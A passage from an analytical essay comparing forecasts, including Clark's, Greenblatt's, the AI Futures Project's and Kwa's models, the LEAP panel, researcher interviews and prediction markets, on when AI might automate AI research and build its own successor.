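If a single successful training run is enough, Clark's event should come before parity. Greenblatt has not published odds for anything that early, but his odds for parity allow a rough estimate. If a model always builds its first successor one year before parity, the chance of a successor by the end of 2028 equals the chance of parity by the end of 2029. That is about 40% if his chance per year stays near 14%. With a two-year lead, the estimate is his chance of parity by the end of 2030, which is just under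 50% because his median falls just after that date.

| What Clark's event requires | Greenblatt's odds by the end of 2028 | Gap to Clark's 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Research at almost full pace without people | 26% | 34 points |
| Parity | 30% | 30 points |
| One successor, a year before parity | About 40% (inferred) | About 20 points |
| One successor, two years before parity | Just under 50% (inferred) | Just over 10 points |

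On these assumptions, the different definitions could explain at most about 20 of the 30 points between Clark's figure and Greenblatt's odds of parity. The two-year lead, which comes from Cotra's guess about the time between adequacy and parity, is also generous, because AI would probably get through that stage faster if parity arrived early. Clark's worry about creativity suggests he means the harder event, so most of the gap is probably a difference of judgement. Allowing for aggressive policies to slow AI, which Greenblatt mostly leaves aside, would widen the gap.

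If one successful run is enough to count as Clark's event, Cotra's forecast may be closer to his than Greenblatt's is. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, so she could easily put the chance of Clark's event by the end of 2028 at 60% and still keep 2030 as her median for parity.

Clark and Greenblatt agree that the models lack creativity or taste, but they disagree about how long this weakness will delay automation. Clark takes rising scores on nearly every benchmark as a sign that the models will gain the remaining skills, while Greenblatt thinks progress has been fastest where answers are easy to check. Greenblatt would therefore have more reason to raise his odds after a large improvement in research taste than after another record on a coding test.

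## Forecasts from quantitative models

Greenblatt and Cotra reach their odds by weighing the evidence as a whole. Other forecasters build quantitative models, in which they state each assumption as a number. They still choose many of the numbers by judgement, but a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and see how much the forecast date changes.

The best-known model of automated AI research comes from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group's dates were later than Clark's when he published his odds in May 2026, but have been earlier since November.

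### How a trend becomes a date

The December 2025 model started from METR's time horizon. The forecasters extended the trend, guessed the length of task an AI would have to complete before a company could do without its coders, and found the date when the trend would reach that length.

The trend may not stay straight, though. Chips, money and researchers may become harder to add, which would slow it. AI may speed up the research that improves AI, which would make the trend steeper. Later doublings may also come more easily than earlier ones, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, and the curve would eventually have to shoot upwards to reach that point.

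The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Using twice as many chips would double effective compute, and so would a training method that needs half as many. Research makes the software more efficient, and the pace of research depends on staff, computing power for experiments and how much the existing AI can help.

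Nobody knows the right value for every setting, so each forecaster gives a range. A computer then runs many simulations of the future, each with values drawn from those ranges. If 40% of the simulations reach Automated Coder by the end of 2028, the model's probability of that outcome is 40%. The published odds also reflect the forecasters' judgement, because they adjust the result for anything they think the model leaves out.

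### Three ways to locate Automated Coder

One input to the model is how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August, estimates this from three trends and combines the results.

Time horizon is the easiest of them to measure, but nobody knows what length of task corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. The forecast also depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that changing this setting could move the forecast date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

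Revenue is a more indirect measure. The forecasters fit a curve relating AI's abilities to the yearly revenue of the leading developer, then guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. But a company can also earn more by using more of its chips to serve customers or by widening its margins, neither of which makes the AI better at coding. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters assume growth will slow to five- to sevenfold.

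They now give most weight to coding uplift. It is hard to measure, but they have a much clearer idea of what level would count as Automated Coder. They also expect its growth to stay closer to a steady exponential, so their forecast depends less on assumptions about how the growth rate changes.

With Kokotajlo's settings, all three trends gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo guessed the settings for all three. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, although they tried to choose the settings before looking at the results.

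### Calculating the date from uplift

The August update also includes a simple version of the uplift method that uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates for these were an uplift of 2x at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for Automated Coder.

The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus one. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so an uplift of 2x is a gain of 1, and one of 20x is a gain of 19. The number of doublings needed is

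log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2,

and at five months each they take about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Doublings | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
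| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | April 2030 |

The full model sets the end point at 32x instead of 20x, which adds only four months. The starting point can matter far more. Going from 1.04x to 2x takes almost two years, because the gain over 1x has to grow from 0.04 to 1, which is more than four and a half doublings.

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. It comes from a METR study whose estimates ranged from 1.04x to 1.2x, and METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The 4x is the average from an April survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well have overestimated the benefit.

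Surveys of Anthropic's staff are also the main evidence for the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The later figure came from an unusually strong model, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. But the surveys may not be comparable, since the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a different kind of average. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

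### From coding to research

The May 2028 date applies only to coding, and people would still have to supply research taste. The company would also have limited computing power for experiments, so further increases in coding speed would help less and less.

The AI Futures Model therefore has a further stage, which ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. During this stage, AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and the company learns more from each experiment. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, if its taste improves quickly, or if automated coding greatly speeds up research despite the shortage of computing power.

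Much of this rests on estimates of how people differ. Lifland's median assumption is that a top researcher's taste is four times as valuable as a typical researcher's, and Kokotajlo's is very similar. They differ more over how fast AI's taste improves, where Kokotajlo's value was 3 and Lifland's was 2.3, even after Lifland raised it in response to an unpublished test.

In August, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was November 2027, and he gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His medians were about a year apart. Adding that gap to the simple calculation's date of May 2028 would put automated research in spring 2029, just after Clark's deadline.

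If Clark means research at full pace without people, the event he predicts requires this stage. A single successful training run might require only mediocre research taste, but an Automated Coder alone isn't enough even for that, because the AI would have to make its own decisions about the training.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The table gives each forecaster's median date for Automated Coder. In the August forecasts, there is an 80% chance that it arrives within the range in the last column.

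| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | August range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | Mid-2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

Most of the change in April came from faster progress on coding tasks. According to *Q1 2026 timelines update*, the forecasters had previously assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the horizon he required for Automated Coder, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. His forecast therefore requires 1.6 fewer doublings, which would take about six months at his new rate.

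The August changes were smaller. By then Kokotajlo gave Automated Coder a slightly better than 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Halstead gave it about 50% by the end of 2028, and Lifland somewhat less. Clark's 60% for 2028 was higher than Halstead's and Lifland's odds for coding alone.

Then METR published an investigation of Anthropic, based on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Even Kokotajlo's August model, the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according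 to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

In the November update, every author now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down much. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. The update also gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

| Forecast | Event | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
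|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May | AI builds its own successor | 30% | 60% |
| Kokotajlo, August | Automated Coder | Just over 50% | Between 50% and 90% |
| Halstead, August | Automated Coder | Over 10% | About 50% |
| Lifland, August | Automated Coder | Over 10% | Under 50% |
| Kokotajlo, August | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% | 50% |
| All authors, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Over 50% | Higher still |
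| All authors, November | TED-AI | 35% to 65% | At least that |

Even their lowest odds for TED-AI are higher than the 30% Clark gave in May for his own event by the same date. Different definitions cannot explain the gap, because TED-AI is a much harder milestone and should have lower odds. Their forecasts also don't allow for a slowdown, but that explains only part of the gap. A forecaster who gave TED-AI a 50% chance if nobody intervened would have to think a slowdown 40% likely before the overall chance fell to 30%.

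### How the November dates were calculated

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's effect on software research for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
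| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. The forecasters ran the existing model and discarded every simulation without a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026. Very few simulations remained, and those had unusual settings. The model gave that speed-up less than a 4% chance, so its occurrence may have been a fluke, but the model may also be badly built, in which case the remaining simulations could be wrong too. The forecasters looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The date moves later if the simulations must match a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, because progress then accelerates less sharply.

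The simpler methods don't depend on the rest of the model, and most of them leave out further acceleration from AI. They still favour 2027, except for one date in mid-2028, which is close to the median implied by Clark's May odds. But they share much of their evidence, so they are not independent confirmations. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic's staff or from METR's work at Anthropic, and readers can check only part of it. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, points out that a public curve supports the near-doubling in the pace of progress, while Anthropic removed much of the evidence about AI's share of it. The 1.7x figure depends on that share.

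### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa built his own model in February 2026, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He thought the AI Futures Model, which has 33 settings, was too complicated and too sensitive to time horizon. His model has eight settings and took about 15 hours to build and write up. The note gives its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.

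Two equations do the work:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of the software, and S′ is how fast it improves. L is the amount of human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Because people work only on the remaining tasks, automation has the same effect as hiring more people. When f reaches 90%, the staff can put ten times as much labour into each task that still needs them. The exponent α sets how much extra labour helps, ζ does the same for computing power, and β sets how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

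The other equation calculates the share of tasks AI can do from effective compute, C × S. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The setting v controls how steep the curve is. Across Kwa's range of values for v, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

A rough calculation shows where a date in the early 2030s comes from. Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, that software was becoming five times as efficient each year, and that computing power was growing 2.6-fold. Together these multiply effective compute by 13 a year. With the midpoints of his ranges, and growth held constant, the milestones fall as follows:

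| Share of research tasks automated | Increase in effective compute since January 2026 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 2,000 times | Start of 2029 |
| 95% | About 19,000 times | Late 2029 |
| 99% | About 2 million times | Late 2031 |

Kwa's simulations give a somewhat later date for AI doing 99% of the work, because they also let computing power grow more slowly after 2029 and improvements become harder to find. But most of the wait comes from the last few percent, since AI does 90% of the work around Clark's deadline and the next nine percentage points take almost as long again.

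Kwa deliberately made the model cautious. AI's share of the work approaches 100% but never reaches it, while in the AI Futures Model AI can take over all coding. He assumes that progress on one task cannot make up for delay on another, so the slowest human work holds up everything else. He also leaves out faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon and gives AI no separate boost from superhuman research taste. One assumption makes the model less cautious, which is that additional computing power can make up for scarce labour more easily than the AI Futures Project assumes.

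Clark's event never strictly happens in this model, because people always do some of the work. Kwa's 99% threshold is a demanding substitute for it. Clark expects present methods to automate everything within a few years if they are good enough at all, whereas Kwa assumes that the last tasks will be automated slowly. A single successful training run without human work could come well before 99%, if the company could skip the remaining tasks once.

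Kwa's starting values also date from before METR's investigation. The 1.7x in the November update is a speedup in overall progress, and labour has a limited effect on overall progress in Kwa's equations. Even with the highest value he allows for α, research staff would have to be about 4.5 times as productive to speed up progress by 1.7x, which means AI would already be doing about 78% of the tasks. With the midpoint settings, the model reaches that share only at the end of 2027. If the November estimate is right, AI research is about a year ahead of Kwa's model.

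He put little weight on his exact date because his settings were educated guesses. He also doubted that anyone could test the model on past data, since AI had automated very little research before 2025. Steeper obstacles to improving software or to automating tasks would delay 99% automation the most, but only both together would push the date beyond 2036. After trying this and similar models, he concluded that any reasonable one would predict superhuman AI researchers by 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

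### How well the models have done

Lifland has long distrusted his own models. The one he used for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, gave a median of December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than Automated Coder. He forecast 2030 instead, to allow for mistakes he hadn't yet found. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth than December 2028, and the AI Futures Project had found problems in its model. For example, until recently the model had left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI with new methods.

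He made a similar adjustment to the new model's forecast. In December his settings gave late 2030 for Automated Coder, and he moved the date to mid-2032, partly because the model assumes that training data improves in step with research methods. Companies may run short of good data, especially if AI-generated material turns out to be a poor replacement. In August Halstead also lowered the chance of Automated Coder by January 2030, from the 70% his simulations gave to 60%.

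The November evidence suggests that such caution can also be mistaken. When the project replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025, its dates for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mainly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation. METR's estimate now points to a larger speed-up than the new model allowed. An unknown error in a model is a good reason to widen the range of dates, but not to move the median in either direction.

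Some older models gave dates that now look too late. Cotra's 2020 model, which estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain, had a median of 2050 for human-level AI. A later model by the researcher Tom Davidson gave 2040. Computing power and software have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and with newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

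In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which an imaginary company goes from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually everything, during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each of the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened. A score of 100% means events were on schedule, and 50% means they were moving at half the predicted pace. The overall pace in February 2026 was about 65%. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which predictions were included and how they were combined. At 75%, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo calculated that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

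The scenario deserves some credit for coming this close after more than a year, even though two of its authors did the scoring. The score is a weaker guide to 2027, because the earlier predictions mostly concern measures such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power, while the later events depend on AI speeding up its own development. The least accurate prediction was about public attention to AI, which has little bearing on the technology.

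Events were behind the scenario in August and five months ahead of it in November, but the November comparison covers only how much AI speeds up progress. In the project's recreation of the scenario's trajectory, the speed-up reaches 1.7x in about April 2027. METR's estimate implied that Anthropic had reached that level in November 2026. Events could be behind the scenario on most other measures and still ahead on this one. This measure matters most for Clark's forecast, but it is also one of the hardest to observe.

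There is also evidence that AI is progressing more slowly than these forecasts predict. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their daily work. The tasks were messier than those in benchmarks, and AI could complete only much shorter ones. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% reliability also grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam's criticism applies most directly to forecasts that start from time horizon. It is harder to apply to METR's findings, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published data as detailed.

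The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that recent evidence points to earlier dates, but thinks some forecasters have overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people had slowed development down. His forecast is later than the AI Futures Project's, but at least as early as Clark's forecast in May.

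## Expert panels and prediction markets

Many of the forecasters in the last two sections read one another's work, and some have changed their odds in response, so they may make the same mistakes. Panels and prediction markets draw on more people, including many who do not forecast AI for a living. But no major panel or market appears to cover Clark's question. Their organisers have asked how long a software task AI will be able to complete, when it will outperform professionals in every office job, and when a company will report that its model has crossed a safety threshold. The market closest to Clark's event requires three rounds of self-improvement, and only two people had traded on it by March 2026.

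### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a three-year survey in which the same people repeatedly answer new questions. Its experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts across many subjects. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026.

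Wave 4 ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and was about AI research. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organisers wanted forecasts about the idea that AI could speed up its own development, and asked about things that might change if it did.

| Wave 4 question | Median expert |
|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% |
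| The same score by the end of 2030 | 33% |
| Value per employee at top AI companies, end of 2030 | $20 million (from $14.2 million) |
| Three companies worth $10 billion each with five or fewer employees | 5% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2032 |
| Newcomers' share of hiring at 15 top technology companies | Stays near 7% until 2040 |

These answers are hard to reconcile with AI companies no longer needing their researchers by 2028. If AI took over most of the work, value per employee would probably rise by more than 40% in five years. But value per employee is a rough measure of research automation, because a company could automate its research and still employ thousands of people to sell the results.

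Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so Clark published his odds while the panel was answering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Wave 8 question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| First AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
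| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | |

For this survey, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to cost no more than five times as much as a person, and most LEAP panelists had to agree that it existed. Like TED-AI, AGI in this sense is much harder to reach than Clark's event.

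The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The experts gave a conditional chance of 25% by 2039, which makes the overall chance by then about 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The forecast for eight-hour tasks is closer to Clark's subject, and it implies an abrupt slowdown. The 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 takes

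log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings

in about eight months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, and the median expert allows at least three years for them. At the rates the AI Futures Project was assuming that spring, they would take about five months. The two medians come from separate questions, so few panelists may have held exactly this pair of views, but the trend gave no sign of such a slowdown.

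On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That nearly matched the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

Greenblatt thought AI would have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time before it could automate research. A working month is about 20 eight-hour days, so anyone who agrees with him and doesn't expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks until 2030 should think it very unlikely that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028.

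### How the panel's outlook changed

The Forecasting Research Institute used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, rather than years until AGI, to measure how participants' forecasts had changed since the first wave. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, while electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

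Individual forecasters changed their dates more, and in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the dates that well-known forecasters gave at different times. Several of them moved their dates later during 2025, as did users of the forecasting site Metaculus. Everyone who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. Two surveys nine months apart could miss most of a swing like that.

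LEAP came closest to asking about automated research in its first wave, when panelists read three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The institute first reported the figure as the chance experts gave the scenario, an error the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

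An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will say the rapid scenario happened gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will, even though the first expects most of the panel to reject that scenario. The institute corrected the wording in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The 23% is not a probability like Clark's 60%, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

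Later waves covered other subjects, with Wave 9 on major risks and Wave 10, in June and July 2026, on possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* shows that the panel is cautious even when it assumes fast progress. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% now. A smaller pilot, METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), was about how much progress might speed up after automation.

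### What a median leaves out

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. In Wave 4, for example, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard coding problems by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%.

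A median can hide the views of a well-informed minority. Suppose 20 of 100 panelists work on automated AI research and give Clark's event a 60% chance, while the other 80 know little about it and say 5%. The median is 5%, the same as if the 20 had never taken part, and the average is only 16%. Giving the specialists so little weight would make the forecast worse if they know more than the others, but could improve it if people go into that field because they already believe in early dates.

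Specialists do not agree either. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automated AI research. Helen Toner discussed the results in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to the episode's summary, the participants tried and failed to agree on what to expect. They had plenty of facts in common, but observers interpret those facts differently. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some see researchers' present use of AI tools as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see ordinary software in a process that people direct.

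### Interviews with AI researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at a leading AI company, four who had left one, and nine academics. The paper gives no odds for the event Clark predicts, but it shows which of his assumptions the researchers share.

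Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research projects alone. Researchers at the companies mostly thought the path was clear, while academics more often expected major obstacles. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) counted 12 people, out of the 21 who gave a clear answer, who expected scaling (the steady growth of models and computing power) to be enough for AI to match human researchers.

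That is 57%, close to Clark's 60%, but it is a share of people and has no date attached, so the 12 could include someone who expects scaling to work by 2045.

The interviews support Clark's worry about creativity more clearly. Fifteen researchers, including optimists, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often thought having ideas would be harder for AI. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad, since AI can already produce many ideas. One PhD student pointed out that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. Eleven researchers named computing power as a possible limit. Sixteen expressed some doubt that improvements would build on one another, which matters more for what happens after AI builds its own successor than for whether it does.

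The sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 25 agreed. The team found some of the researchers by searching for papers on self-improvement and others through personal contacts. Field alone developed the categories, and the team used Claude to sort the participants' positions on several questions.

Interviewees offered several explanations for the gap between company and university researchers. Company researchers have seen progress at first hand, and one recalled arguments from earlier years that had turned out to be false. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies, which have investors to impress. Clark also sees progress at first hand, and his forecast may be biased for the same reasons.

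The interviews are also more than a year old. By August 2026, when Field wrote his essay, AI had already passed some of the milestones his interviewees had said would signal imminent self-improvement, including top human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also described an agent built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that changes its training code, trains a model, keeps the change if it helps, and starts again.

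### How accurate these groups have been

LEAP's clearest miss so far is in coding. The median expert in Wave 4 expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to be 14% in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030.

A reader's comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's post makes the miss, five years' expected progress in a few weeks, look smaller. The set had only 15 hard problems, so 14% means about two correct answers and 33% means five, a difference of about three problems. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems solved by at least one model from three to five.

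The Forecasting Research Institute had found the same kind of error before, in a 2025 paper showing that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI's progress on three other benchmarks. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it examined forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On the 38 questions about AI and other risks that had been settled by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. A panel may therefore lose less accuracy by including non-specialists than one might expect.

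Another group did better at forecasting AI's progress during 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of a survey of 421 people. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
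| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

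Forecasters who follow AI closely can therefore also be too optimistic. Some supported high forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified by arguing that companies were training their models for the test and that scores usually climb quickly in the middle of the range. Epoch AI thought these were good arguments and found the lower result slightly puzzling. The forecasters were wrong about the timing, since the best score Clark cited the following May, on what he calls simply SWE-Bench, was 93.9%. Separately, some respondents expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public, but by the end of 2025 that had hardly happened.

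The revenue error is more interesting than the benchmark errors because revenue depends on whether AI is useful to customers. This group was probably more enthusiastic about rapid progress than almost anyone, yet it predicted only about half the revenue the companies earned.

### How far to move towards Clark

The LEAP panel's record is a good reason to expect AI to reach any given benchmark score earlier than the panel predicts, but a weaker reason to expect automated research earlier. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than people who expected them by 2030, though the difference could be chance. Forecasters can agree on next year's scores but interpret them so differently that their timelines differ by decades, as was roughly the case with Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil.

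A reader could try correcting the panel's dates by a fixed factor. The experts' conditional median for AGI, 2050, was 24 years away when they gave it. If progress is twice as fast as they expect, AGI arrives in 2038, and if it is four times as fast, in 2032. Building a successor should be easier than AGI and could come several years before it, so Clark's dates remain possible under the fourfold correction. But the choice between two and four is a guess, because a reader can't tell from the experts' error on a 15-problem coding test how wrong they are about AI's effect on every office job.

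Clark's 60% also depends on his assumption that rising scores will bring creativity and judgement with them. The panel's misses don't test this assumption, and many researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had doubts about it. A better reason for moving towards Clark's estimate is that the panel answered in the spring. It had not seen the results of TasteVal, the test of research taste that helped change Clark's mind, or METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

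### Markets on self-improvement

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. A trader who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, but this works only if enough people trade. Traders also bet on the written rule that decides whether the shares pay out, which may differ from the event a reader has in mind.

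The closest market to Clark's event is Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles*, where people bet play money called mana. To qualify, a single AI system must find a way to change its own training, design or operation, make the change, and improve by at least 5% on a standard benchmark. It must do this three times in a row without human help in between, and it cannot pick from a list of improvements that people have prepared. An independent party must verify the result.

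The rule requires three verified cycles, which is more than Clark requires, but it is easier to meet in other ways. The system does not have to be a frontier model, and it can qualify by improving the way it runs instead of training a successor. For example, a small model that made itself 5% better three times might count.

In March 2026 the market's odds were 26% before October 2027 and 44% before October 2028. Interpolating between the listed dates gives about 31% by the end of 2027 and 45% by the end of 2028, compared with Clark's 30% and 60%. The near-match for 2027 means little, because only two traders had taken part, exchanging 189 mana in total. They had also left an implausible pattern in the later odds uncorrected. The odds were 50% for both December 2029 and December 2030, which implies no chance of the event happening in 2030, and 11 points higher for 2031.

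Those odds also included a 12% chance that a system would meet the rule before October 2026. If none did, the 44% for October 2028 falls to

(44 − 12) / (100 − 12) ≈ 36%,

before anyone allows for the news since March, which would probably push it back up.

### Markets on company announcements

Other questions depend on what a company reports. OpenAI's safety framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps each of them as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would judge by either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace.

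| Event | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 | Who forecast it | Date of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports "High" (Manifold) | 43% to 46% | 59% to 63% | 3 traders, 870 mana | December 2025 |
| OpenAI reports "High" (Metaculus) | | About 50% | 45 forecasters | October 2025 |
| OpenAI reports "Critical" (Metaculus) | | Under 50%; median September 2031 | 45 forecasters | October 2025 |
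| Google DeepMind reports crossing an AI research threshold (FutureSearch) | 31% | | AI forecasting system | October 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI (Solflare) | 26% | | Traders using real money | April 2026 |

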